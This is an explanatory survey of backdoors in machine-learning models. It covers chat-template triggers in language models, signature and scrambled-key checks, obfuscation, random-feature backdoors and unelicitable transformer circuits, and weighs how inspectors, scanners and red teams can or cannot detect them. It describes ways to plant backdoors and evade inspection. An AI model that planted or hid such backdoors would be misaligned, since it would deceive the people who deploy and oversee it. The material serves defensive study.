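The search works only if the logs hold the exact values that the model received. Saving images in a lossy format such as JPEG scrambles the low bits and erases the key from the logs. It can also spoil the confirmation test, because an inspector who writes the key into an image and saves it as a JPEG may get an ordinary answer from the model and wrongly dismiss the constant as harmless.

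Tracing the culprit is harder. A match in the logs doesn't prove that the supplier sold the service, because anyone who had read the model could have used the key. A bank that bought its classifier directly from Snoogle at least knows whom to ask, but many models pass through several strangers before reaching their users. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes GGUF, a widely used file format for sharing language models. Volunteers often convert a developer's model to this format and republish it, and the files carry no signatures or records of who built them. If someone kept the copies from each stage, an investigator can compare them to find where the check first appears.

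### The right file and the right encoding

Everything so far assumes that the inspector has the model that actually runs. A supplier who hosts the classifier can show the bank h and answer customers with h̃. Even a buyer who runs the model itself may inspect one version and deploy another, because software usually translates a network into a more efficient form before use. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, therefore advise checking the compiled computation graph (the final list of operations and the connections between them) after all optimisation. They point out that the translation software could itself insert a backdoor.

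The inspector must also know how the software converts an input into the numbers the network reads. A constant such as 1011 is useless without knowing which pixels it refers to and how the program rescales and reorders them. In a language model, the constant may be a token number, which the inspector needs the model's vocabulary to turn back into text. The delivered software normally contains this information, so a patient inspector can work it out. If the inspector misses any of it, the test won't activate the backdoor and the model will wrongly appear safe.

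### How well people spot the check

Reese and colleagues think inspection is enough to catch backdoors in a model's architecture. They argue that most buyers use well-known published designs, so any deviation would need a justification, and that verifying the design on delivery is "a relatively straightforward process". TrojAI left architectural backdoors out of its studies for this reason. Two groups of researchers have tested people on a similar task, with much less reassuring results.

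Langford and colleagues showed 11 machine-learning students and researchers pairs of networks as Python code, gave them a minute to read each, and asked which they preferred. When one network in a pair had a backdoor, participants chose it 33% of the time, mostly for reasons such as coding style and familiarity. Langford's team then warned them that the code might contain backdoors and gave them two minutes per network to point out anything suspicious. Participants identified the backdoor in 37% of 30 reviews of backdoored networks, and suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 reviews of clean ones.

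Reviewers' success varied a lot with the disguise. Four out of five found the backdoor in one network, but only one in eight found it in another, where the check worked on the network's output values and looked like a routine final step. A third backdoor used variables whose names looked identical but contained letters from different alphabets. One reviewer in six caught it, even though the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters. Reviewers most often wrongly suspected a standard passage that downloads trained weights, followed by one that rescales images using fixed numbers. It is sensible to suspect fixed numbers when looking for a key, but ordinary model code contains many of them.

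Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study with 14 practitioners, mostly doctoral students. Each received clean and backdoored versions of the code for Qwen3-VL and BLIP, and had 15 minutes to say which they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten the backdoored BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. The check took up about 1–1.5% of each file.

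Both studies are small, and the researchers treat their results as qualitative. They also tested only a quick read, whereas a bank that suspected its supplier would pay someone to spend days on the file. The researchers disguised their checks as ordinary arithmetic because they expected reviewers to catch a plain one. Langford and colleagues assume that any careful buyer already looks for an explicit condition that tests for a specific input, and the simple low-bit backdoor contains such a condition when it is not disguised. Reviewers would probably catch it more often than the backdoors in these studies, though neither study tested it.

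The disagreement with TrojAI is partly about method, because the participants had to recognise a backdoor by reading, whereas Reese and colleagues have in mind a comparison with a published design. The participants in the second study had both versions of each file, and a line-by-line comparison would have shown every altered line. But a buyer doesn't always have a trustworthy original. Langford and colleagues note that popular implementations of ResNet-18 differ from one another and from the original description, so a deviation alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

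The researchers also tested the January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard on the six backdoored networks from their study. GPT-3.5 found none of the backdoors. Bard found many and generally did better than the human participants, but it often flagged harmless components and sometimes refused to answer. Far more capable models have since replaced both, so these results are a poor guide to what an automated reviewer can do now.

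### Scanners and trusted copies

A check for the key can also be in plain view and go unnoticed because no person or tool examines it. Fogel and colleagues demonstrated this with chat templates. A chat template is a small program, stored in the same file as a language model's weights, that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. The researchers added a few lines that search the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if it is there, insert hidden instructions before the conversation. The key is visible because the phrase is stored in the file as readable text. Across 18 models, the trigger cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average, and the models behaved normally without it.

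The researchers uploaded several of these models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and later removed them. The site's scans, which include malware detection and two commercial scanning tools, did not flag them. According to Fogel and colleagues, the scanners worked as intended. They look for files that would attack the computer, for instance by running unauthorised code when opened, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt does not do this.

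The researchers propose catching this trick with a scanner that flags files that combine a loop over the messages, a test of the user's words against a fixed phrase, and an inserted instruction. They report that it would have flagged both of the poisoned files they assessed. An attacker who expected such a scanner could encode the phrase to avoid detection. The researchers informed Hugging Face and the software company LM Studio, but neither immediately committed to fixing the problem.

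A buyer can also compare the template with the one that the model's developer published. This takes little effort and would catch the attack, but it would also flag the many templates that organisations have customised for good reasons. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so a small team could cover them all by reading each template once.

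*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) recommends a similar comparison for computation graphs. A defender computes a short fingerprint of the entire graph, not just the weights, and checks it against a stored fingerprint from a trusted release, so any added operation causes a mismatch.

Comparing only the shape of the graph can miss tampering. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a tampered ResNet-18 whose graph matches the clean one in its sequence of 49 operations, its data dimensions and its file size of 42.65 megabytes. The attacker had changed only the weights. A buyer with a trusted original could detect the change by comparing fingerprints of the graph and weights together. The bank has no trusted original because Snoogle trained the model for it.

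Drawing the graph can help a buyer in that position, but Langford and colleagues report that one popular drawing tool shows only the components with trainable parameters, which leaves out most architectural backdoors. A complete drawing can also mislead, since part of the harmless object detector YOLOv5 looks a lot like a backdoor.

Their more useful suggestion is to follow the raw input. Someone who plants a backdoor without knowing what weights the buyer will train can only build its check on data whose meaning is fixed in advance, such as the input. Few parts of a network handle the raw input, so the inspector can trace it to the first trainable layer and confirm that nothing else uses it on the way.

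This works well for a key in the low bits, because ordinary layers mix the pixels and soon blur such tiny differences. But it doesn't cover every case, because Snoogle trains the weights itself and knows them all, so it could place the check inside layers that the inspector would treat as ordinary.

### A few weights among millions

ResNet-18 has about eleven million weights. A unit that matches a 128-bit key uses 128 of them, or roughly one in 87,000. An inspector would see the key immediately in that unit, but has to find the unit first.

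Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a public test of this kind of search. The trading firm designed a network that outputs 0 for almost every input, published it with all its weights, and challenged readers to work out what it did. Trying random inputs was hopeless, as with a 128-bit key, so solvers had to study the weights. In *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), one solver describes a network with 2,721 linear layers, 55 inputs and whole-number weights, and recovers the hidden message directly from those weights.

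The puzzle shows that people can recover a hidden check from weights alone, even in a network with thousands of layers. But it was easier than a real inspection. The solvers knew there was something to find, and Jane Street had suggested starting with the last two layers. The weights were whole numbers, which trained weights almost never are, so the solvers could see at a glance that the network had been constructed rather than trained. The check also wasn't embedded in a large, otherwise normal classifier.

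Automated searches of weights have had mixed results. In the TrojAI programme, one approach computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, extremes and spread of the weights, and trained a program to use them to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues report its scores as the probability that it ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Over seven rounds, its scores ranged from 0.72 in a malware-detection round to 0.99 in three others, two on malware detection and one on reinforcement-learning agents. The method also needs a supply of models already labelled clean or backdoored, which a bank with a single classifier doesn't have.

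In a separate comparison with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed, detection got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more room for many slight changes that add up to a strong signal. Those backdoors came mostly from training on doctored data, which spreads their effect over many weights, whereas a hand-built matching unit concentrates its effect in a few. Layer-wide statistics would reveal the unit if its weights or threshold were unusually large, but a planter can shrink both in proportion and compensate in a later layer. The signs of the weights would still reveal the key, but only to an inspector who examined the units one by one.

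## Hiding the key while the check stays visible

An inspector can activate the low-bit backdoor because the model stores the key that the backdoor checks for. But a model can check for a key without storing it. Careful websites, for example, store only a scrambled form of each password, which is enough to test a login but doesn't let a thief who steals the file log in. A planter can scramble the backdoor key in the same way, or use a digital signature instead. With either method the check stays visible, so someone who reads the model can still find the backdoor but can't use it.

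### Storing a scrambled key

The scrambling needs a one-way function f, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Given f(s) for a random input s, no efficient algorithm can find an input that f maps to f(s), except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

The problem that hides the key must be hard when the instance is drawn at random, as Kalavasis and colleagues show with a design that fails. Suppose the planter puts a logical formula into the model, and the backdoor opens for anyone who supplies true-or-false values that satisfy it. No known efficient algorithm finds such values for every formula, but for any particular formula, an algorithm with the solution written into it recognises the backdoor at once. Nobody knows whether finding satisfying values is hard for randomly drawn formulas.

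Kalavasis and colleagues therefore use a pseudorandom generator (PRG). This is a fixed function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. In their definition the seed has λ bits and the output 2λ bits, and every efficient algorithm A must satisfy

|Pr[A(PRG(s\*)) = 1] − Pr[A(r\*) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

where s\* is a random seed, r\* is a truly random string of 2λ bits, and negl(λ) is a negligible quantity. The left-hand side is the same kind of advantage as in the game that defines undetectability. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. They are also one-way themselves. At most 2^λ of the 2^2λ possible strings come from a seed, so anyone who could recover seeds could tell the generator's outputs from random strings, which almost never have one.

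In the digit classifier, the planter would draw a 128-bit seed s\* and store only the 256-bit string PRG(s\*). The check reads the lowest bits of the 128 key pixels, applies the generator to them and compares the result with the stored string. Activate writes s\* and the answer into the image as before.

An inspector of this model finds the check, the pixel positions and the stored string, but none of these reveals s\*. Watching the internal values, which revealed the clear key, no longer helps either. The inspector could compute everything that happens inside the check from the generator and the stored string alone, so any method of extracting s\* by watching would also reverse the generator.

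An inspector can't tell whether the check can ever succeed. If the planter had stored a random 256-bit string instead, then with overwhelming probability no seed would match it and the backdoor could never be activated. Telling the two cases apart would break the generator, and attempts to hide the check itself build on this difficulty. The inspector doesn't need to settle the question, though, because a digit classifier has no use for such an override even if it can never be activated.

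Scrambling protects only keys that are too long to guess. Anyone who can read the check can copy it and try candidate keys on their own computer, without querying the model. They would immediately find the 37-cent key or a 14-bit key in the loan application. With a word list and enough time, they could also find a trigger phrase made of ordinary words.

The larger weakness is that every activated image carries s\* unscrambled in its low bits. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that anyone who sees this value once can make many activating inputs. A bank that has the model and has kept its inputs can easily find s\* by running the check on each stored input. The first one that passes contains s\*, which the bank can then write into clean images to confirm the backdoor. The repair therefore protects the planter only until the first customer submits an activated image.

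### Checking a signature

Revealing the seed s\* is dangerous because it works on every input. Digital signatures avoid this by giving each input a different password. A signature scheme has three procedures. Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a matching public verification key vk. Sign uses sk to compute a signature for a message. Verify uses vk to accept or reject a signature on a message.

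The forger knows vk and can request signatures on many messages, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. The scheme is secure if the forger still has only a negligible chance of producing a message and signature that Verify accepts and that the forger hasn't already received as a pair. Cryptographers call this strong unforgeability, because it also rules out forging a second valid signature on a message that already has one. Schemes with this property exist if one-way functions do, so signatures need no stronger assumption than scrambling does.

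Goldwasser and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that, given such a scheme, every training procedure Train has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Backdoor trains an ordinary model h, draws a key pair, and splits the input bits into three parts (w, y, σ). The part σ is as long as a signature, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. The delivered model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts

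h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

The backdoor key is sk, which only the planter has. To get the answer 1 ("approve"), Activate sets y to 0, signs w and y together, and replaces σ with the signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, where n is the length of a signature in bits.

Ed25519, one of the schemes that Ngo and colleagues tested, has 512-bit signatures. In an image for the digit classifier, the signature and the four answer bits would take up the lowest bits of 516 of the 784 pixels, and about half of those bits would change. The signature would cover the image's other 5,760 bits, including the four answer bits.

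The proof of black-box undetectability turns a successful distinguisher into a forger. The models h̃ and h answer identically until they receive an input with a valid signature, so a distinguisher with advantage a must submit such an input with probability at least a. A forger can train a model h, let the distinguisher query it, test every query with vk, and output the first one that passes. This forger succeeds with probability at least a, so a must be negligible if signatures are hard to forge.

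The argument still works if everyone knows vk. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even someone with the complete description of h̃ can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from h. That is more than black-box undetectability requires, but it doesn't make the backdoor white-box undetectable, because someone reading the description can recognise the verifier without finding an input it accepts.

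### What activated inputs reveal

Non-replicability concerns customers and bystanders who collect activated inputs. Most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, with or without a backdoor, so they would fail a simple test requiring that nobody without the key can find two nearby inputs with different answers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore compare two situations.

In the real world, an observer has the model h̃ and can send inputs to Activate, choosing each one in the light of earlier results, and gets back the activated versions. In the ideal world, the observer has only h̃. In both worlds, the observer wins by producing a pair of inputs (x\*, x̃\*) with

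‖x\* − x̃\*‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x\*) ≠ h̃(x̃\*)

The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient real-world observer, there is an efficient ideal-world observer for which

Pr[real observer wins] − Pr[ideal observer wins] ≤ negl(n)

In other words, the activated inputs must not help anyone find new ones.

The definition also forbids the observer from submitting a received activated input as x̃\*. Otherwise the observer could win without making anything new, by pairing a received activated input with a nearby input that has no valid signature. This rule leaves a gap, because the observer can still submit a received pair in reverse, with the activated input as x\* and the customer's original as x̃\*. Barring received activated inputs from both positions closes the gap.

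The proof then has the ideal observer imitate the real one by drawing a new key pair (sk′, vk′), replacing vk in the model with vk′, and running the real observer on the altered model. The ideal observer uses sk′ to make any activated input the real observer asks for. Neither input in a winning pair can carry a valid signature, because that would be a forgery. So h itself must give the two inputs different answers, which makes the pair an ordinary adversarial example that also works on the original model. The ideal observer finds this pair without seeing any genuine activated inputs.

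This guarantee covers people who have read the code, since both observers hold the full model. It doesn't stop anyone from resubmitting an activated input, but a Snoogle customer who wants to change the loan amount by one cent needs a new signature.

The guarantee holds only if the signature covers every part of the input that affects the planted answer. In van Harskamp's backdoored TinyBERT, the last character of the signed text determines that answer. Van Harskamp chose this over a separate, unsigned answer character, which anyone with one activated input could change without invalidating the signature.

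The attack that Ngo and colleagues built on image classifiers has a more serious gap of this kind. The message they sign contains a text chosen by the planter and the image's true label, but not the image itself. They claim non-replicability, with a proof that follows Goldwasser and colleagues, but someone with one activated image can copy its low bits into any other image of the same size, and the signature will still be valid. In their procedure, a valid message with label 5 makes the model answer 4, so one activated image from class 5 is enough to have any image of that size classified as 4. Signing the image's higher-order bits as well would prevent this, so the theorem is sound for the general construction but doesn't cover the attack they tested.

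### Which secrets the model contains

Kalavasis and colleagues combine both repairs. Their backdoored program switches to the planted behaviour only if

PRG(x_PRG) = PRG(s\*) and Verify(pk, x_C, x_S) = 1

Here x_C is the high-order part of the input, x_PRG and x_S are two blocks of low-order bits, and pk is the verification key. The construction then obfuscates the whole program. According to the paper, obfuscation is essential for non-replicability, because without it anyone who inspected the network would see the signature scheme's secret key.

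Their formula doesn't support this. It contains pk and PRG(s\*), but not the signing key, because Verify doesn't need one. Without obfuscation, a reader would see the check, which bits it reads, the two public values and the planted behaviour. If a careless programmer stored s\* and had the model compute PRG(s\*) each time, the reader would also learn s\* but couldn't sign anything. The construction of Goldwasser and colleagues uses no obfuscation and is still non-replicable. Obfuscation is needed for a separate guarantee, hiding that the backdoor exists.

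The key can't stay hidden if the model checks inputs with a message authentication code, such as the widely used HMAC. The same secret key both makes and checks the tags on messages, so the model would have to contain it. Anyone who can read the model could then copy the key and activate the backdoor on any input.

### What an inspector can do without the key

Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide their verifier, and signature checks stand out in a classifier. These checks need a hash function, which condenses a message into a short string, and often arithmetic that neural networks don't otherwise use. Standard hash functions contain published constants that a defender can search for.

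Van Harskamp tried to disguise the verifier by rebuilding both the hash function and the signature check as neural networks. The disguised model took more than six times as long to run as plain TinyBERT, mostly because of the hash. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature scheme whose verifier fits into a four-layer network, which would add little to a large model, but they don't prove that someone reading the model would fail to notice it.

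An inspector who has found the verifier can't confirm it by writing the key into clean images, but can use the ideal observer's trick. The inspector puts their own verification key into a copy of the model, signs a few images with the matching signing key, and checks that they activate the backdoor. This shows people who can't read the code what the branch does. It doesn't show that anyone holds the original signing key, but a buyer can reject the model without knowing whether anyone does.

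Disconnecting the override still recovers h. Retraining is still a poor substitute, because ordinary data never makes the verifier accept. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a planter can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent doesn't change it.

The buyer may also want to keep the disconnected verifier as an alarm. Run on stored and incoming inputs, it detects every activated one, with practically no false alarms. A match is also better evidence about the culprit than it would be if the key were readable in the model, because only someone with access to the signing key could have made a valid signature. If investigators found a signing key on Snoogle's machines, they could use a single test signature to check whether it belonged to the model.

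### Unelicitable backdoors in language models

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues use the scrambled key without a signature, because text doesn't divide neatly into a part to sign and a part to hide the signature in. One activated prompt therefore reveals the seed to anyone who knows how the planter hides bits in text. Kalavasis and colleagues also leave open what non-replicability should mean for prompts.

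Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues presented *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the team built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A backdoor is unelicitable if even a defender with all the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates it.

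This matters for red teams, who search for prompts that make a model misbehave. With white-box access they can usually follow the model's gradients towards such a prompt, but a cryptographic check leaves them no useful gradient. A red team that finds no bad behaviour has therefore learned very little about whether the model has a backdoor of this kind. An unelicitable backdoor can still be detectable, and Kaneko lists unelicitability and undetectability as separate properties. The scrambled key in the digit classifier is unelicitable until somebody sees an activated image, yet anyone who reads the model carefully can find the check.

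The planter has to write such a check into the model directly. Kaneko argues that a secret key can stay hidden in the weights only if it gets there some way other than through the training labels.

### Ownership marks and other benign uses

An owner who plants a keyed backdoor in their own model can use it to prove ownership. Ngo and colleagues built such an ownership mark from 100 images of handwritten digits, using a secret key to assign them arbitrary labels. The CIFAR-10 model gave the assigned label for all 100 images when the auditor also supplied valid signatures, and for 14 when the signatures were invalid, close to the 10 expected by chance. The mark doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary images, and it survives retraining of the classifier because the verifier is separate from it.

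They also reversed the check to lock out unauthorised users. With the right key, the CIFAR-10 model was as accurate as the clean network, and without it the model classified only 9.91% of the test images correctly. In their version, users send the signing key with each request. This loses an advantage of signatures, which let users sign requests themselves without revealing the key.

A third use is tracing leaks. Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 customers and gave each customer's copy of the model its own secret labels for the same 100 images. Every copy matched its own labels perfectly. On another customer's labels, the CIFAR-10 copies scored 10.04% on average and never more than 23%, so an owner who found a leaked copy could tell whose it was.

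All three uses fail against someone who can read the model, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge by requiring black-box access. A thief with the file can delete the verifier and keep the classifier. Even without the file, a thief can train a new model on the model's answers, and the copy won't contain the mark.

Bogdanov and colleagues propose an ownership mark that has no separate verifier to delete. The model's trainer plants a secret vector z in the random weights of the first layer. To prove authorship, the trainer reveals z, and anyone can check that the model's outputs on z and on an all-zero input are unusually close. Nobody else can efficiently find such a vector, even with all the weights. But as with the scrambled key, once the trainer has revealed z, anyone can present it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove they know a secret without revealing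 it.

Signatures can also protect a classifier's inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who constructed learning tasks in which the inputs carry signatures and the classifier verifies them. Adversarial examples may still exist, but no efficient attacker can find them because that would require forging a signature.

### The three checks compared

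The space needed in the input is calculated for about 128 bits of security using Ed25519 signatures, excluding the bits that encode the answer.

| | Clear key | Scrambled key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-related data in the model | the key bk | PRG(s\*) | the verification key vk |
| Space needed in the input | 128 bits | 128 bits | 512 bits |
| Can queries alone reveal the backdoor? | no | no | no |
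| Can a reader see the check? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can a reader activate the backdoor? | yes | no | no |
| Can someone with one activated input make others? | yes | yes | no, if the signature covers the rest of the input |
| Can a reader search stored inputs for past uses? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can a reader disconnect the check? | yes | yes | yes |

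## Backdoors that inspection of the full model cannot find

A signature check keeps outsiders from using a backdoor, but someone who reads the model carefully will still find it. To pass white-box inspection, the planter has to deliver a model in which inspectors can find nothing that an honest model would lack. Researchers have found two ways to do this, both of which work only under strict conditions. The planter can scramble the whole program so that nobody can tell whether it contains a check, or can leave out the check and hide the key as a secret direction in weights that are supposed to look random.

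### Obfuscating the whole program

Obfuscation turns a program into another that computes the same function at a similar cost but is very hard to understand. Ideally, reading the obfuscated program would teach a person nothing that they couldn't learn by querying it. Cryptographers proved more than twenty years ago that no method achieves this for every program, and settled on a weaker notion called indistinguishability obfuscation. Suppose C₀ and C₁ are two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input. An obfuscator O satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every efficient algorithm A,

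|Pr[A(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

where λ is the security parameter. If one program computes x + x and the other computes 2x, nobody can efficiently tell from the obfuscated version which one the programmer started with. The definition promises nothing about two programs that differ on even a single input.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered indistinguishability obfuscation in 2022. They thought it might make a backdoor harder to remove without ruining the classifier, but that its guarantee was too weak for white-box undetectability. The guarantee covers only programs that give the same answer on every input, and an honest model and a backdoored one give different answers on activated inputs. An obfuscated network also looks nothing like an ordinary trained one, so an inspector could spot the obfuscation itself.

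Kalavasis and colleagues use the scrambled key to overcome the first obstacle. To argue that the backdoor is undetectable, they replace their program with others, one small step at a time.

The first step replaces the stored string PRG(s\*) with a truly random one. As before, no efficient algorithm can detect the swap, and the check can almost certainly never succeed afterwards. The program then computes exactly the same function as the honest model h, so indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell this program, once obfuscated, from an obfuscated h of the same size. Each step adds only a negligible advantage, so the total is negligible too. The argument does not use the program's signature check.

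### Why the honest models must be obfuscated too

This argument shows only that the backdoored model resembles an obfuscated version of h, not h itself. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume an "honest obfuscated pipeline", in which every honest supplier trains a network, obfuscates it and releases only the obfuscated version. Under this assumption, their theorem covers any training method.

The theorem fails without the assumption that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks. If they released ordinary networks, a distinguisher could win nearly every round of the game just by checking whether the model was obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that a white-box undetectable backdoor for arbitrary training procedures is unlikely to exist, so some restriction is needed. They defend theirs by pointing out that suppliers have honest reasons to obfuscate, because weights can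 reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data.

Because of the restriction, the bank can simply refuse models that it can't read. At present it would lose nothing by doing so, because nobody can run this kind of obfuscation on a useful network. The method translates the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and translates the result back into a network. The security of some candidate obfuscators rests on well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting constructions as far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own "purely theoretical" and leave open whether a practical, heuristic obfuscator could replace the ideal one. A planter who used a heuristic obfuscator would no longer have a proof that the backdoor is undetectable, and an inspector could look for weaknesses in that particular obfuscator.

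### A secret direction in random weights

The second approach doesn't require honest suppliers to do anything strange. It uses a known training method in which part of the network is random and stays random. In this method, called random Fourier features, each unit i of the single hidden layer has a list of random weights gᵢ and a random shift bᵢ. The unit multiplies each input coordinate by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. It then adds the shift and takes a cosine. Training sets only the final weights wᵢ:

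h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

An honest supplier draws every entry of gᵢ from the standard bell curve, so the honest first layer has an exactly known distribution.

The planter of Goldwasser and colleagues draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5, for every unit. Everything else about the training stays honest. Activate simply adds the key to the input:

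x′ = x + bk

Activating the backdoor shifts the angle inside each cosine by half a turn, plus some number of whole turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose a network has two units whose cosines are 0.8 and −0.3, with final weights 0.5 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34, which means "approve". After activation, the cosines are −0.8 and 0.3, the sum is −0.34, and the answer is "deny". The network has no branch for an inspector to find, because it does the same arithmetic on every input.

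Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If each gᵢ is a point in space, honest points form a round cloud. The planter's points also look like a round cloud from almost every angle, but along the direction of bk they fall into thin parallel layers. Anyone who knows that direction can see the layers immediately, but others have to search for it in a space with thousands of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that a common kind of backdoor detector, which searches for directions in which the data vary unusually, fails here. They also cite evidence that several broader families of statistical methods fail.

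The proof of undetectability assumes that it is hard to distinguish such layered points from a plain round cloud, a problem called continuous learning with errors. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed that an efficient solution would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems, though nobody has proved that they are hard.

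If they are, the guarantee holds even against an inspector who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It also holds whatever method trains the final layer, including methods that certify this layer as robust to small changes.

### What the guarantee costs the planter

For an input with d coordinates and any constant c, the theorem lets the planter choose a key that changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates and has a Euclidean length of 2d^(1/2c). The proof relies on the difficulty of a lattice problem with about as many dimensions as the key has changed coordinates, so a larger c makes the change to the input smaller but also makes the lattice problem easier. If d is a million and c is 10, the key changes only about four coordinates, and lattice problems in four dimensions are easy. The proof then gives the planter no assurance that the key is hidden, though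 an inspector might still be unable to find it. With c = 2, the key changes a thousand coordinates and the lattice problem is much harder, but the key's length rises from about 4 to about 63.

The sign reversal is also slightly imprecise, because the inner products are only close to half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the trained classifier keeps every input a minimum distance from the line between "approve" and "deny". The backdoor might not flip the decision for inputs closer to the line, but the planter could move those across with an ordinary adversarial search.

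Another weakness is that even the first customer can recover the key. Activate adds the same bk to every input, so the customer can subtract their original application from the edited one to get bk, then use it on any other application. Goldwasser and colleagues accept this and describe the backdoor as highly replicable.

The same leak helps the bank, which can use a suspected key to compute ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ for every unit in the model. In a network without a backdoor, the fractional parts of these results would be spread almost evenly, so each result would have about a 2% chance of lying within 0.01 of a half-integer. The chance that all 1,200 results would do so is about 10^−2039. A leak from one customer therefore makes it easy to prove a backdoor that no efficient inspection can find.

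### Whether the key is worth having

Bogdanov and colleagues criticise this backdoor because an outsider who has the model can do better than someone who has the key. By their measure, its strength is below 1. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing the problem.

The objection doesn't invalidate the proof of undetectability, but it implies that honest random-feature networks have the same weakness. The outsider's search must work about equally well on them, because otherwise running the search and checking whether it succeeded would distinguish backdoored models from honest ones. Since its honest models are not robust, this construction can't supply a backdoored model that is indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one.

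Snoogle's customers might still pay for the key because a loan applicant, unlike the outsider in this comparison, who has the full model, has never seen the bank's weights.

### A backdoor that survives unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues designed their own backdoor so that the key would give its holder a provable advantage. It works on a network whose first layer multiplies the n input coordinates by a random matrix A to produce m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this layer. The key z is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, for which every entry of Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input therefore hardly changes what the first layer passes to the rest of the network.

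A toy layer with one output and the weights 0.9, 0.5, −0.3 and 1.1 shows how this can happen. The signs +, +, +, − give 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 1.1 = 0. With hundreds of weights, there are so many sign patterns that some must nearly cancel, even in a matrix without a backdoor. Finding one is believed to be hard, but whoever plants the backdoor knows one because they choose the signs first and then draw weights to match.

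Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) prove that without the key no efficient algorithm can find any two inputs that the model maps so close together. This result relies on the standard assumption that learning with errors, another lattice problem, is hard. Undetectability needs no such assumption, and any inspector's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

There are three conditions. The first layer must be random, frozen and compressing. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values. The later layers must neither greatly magnify differences nor erase them, so any two inputs with nearly the same output must already have collided in the first layer.

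The last condition excludes ordinary classifiers, because a final layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten classes, or to "approve" and "deny", erases most differences. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on an embedding model, which turns a picture into a list of numbers that can be compared with the lists for other pictures. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing. A simple classifier using the model's output was about 89% accurate. The lists for an ankle boot and its altered copy were much closer together than the lists for two different ankle boots. A system that recognises items by comparing such lists could be made to miss a match or report a false one.

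The demonstration is too small for the theorem to be useful. Its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, which rules out very little. For √(m/n) to fall to 0.01, the layer would have to output only one number for every 10,000 inputs.

In the efficient test that comes close to this bound, the inspector adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. For an honest layer of this size, the expected total is 784 × 256 = 200,704, with a standard deviation of about 634. The weights of a tampered layer have almost no component in the direction of z, which lowers the expected total by about 256. This shift is 0.4 standard deviations, so the test has an advantage of about 0.16, and an inspector using it would guess correctly about 58 times in 100.

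In one further experiment, on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, adding the planted key moved the output by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best key found by three search algorithms moved it by 0.03. But a matrix of that size without a planted key would almost certainly have no key that precise, so an inspector with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient inspectors still could not, but leave the question open.

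### The random-feature backdoor in ordinary code

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* reports the first detailed attempt in this literature to run the 2022 construction. The attempt used only standard Python numerical libraries, showing that the attack doesn't need specialist cryptographic software.

Their networks had 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, and the key touched 10 inputs. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on ordinary data, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of the answers, while a random fake key reversed 48.9%, about what chance would give. The researchers traced the shortfall from 100% to weights that weren't close enough to the half-integer pattern. When the weights were closer to it, the key reversed at least 99.8% of the answers.

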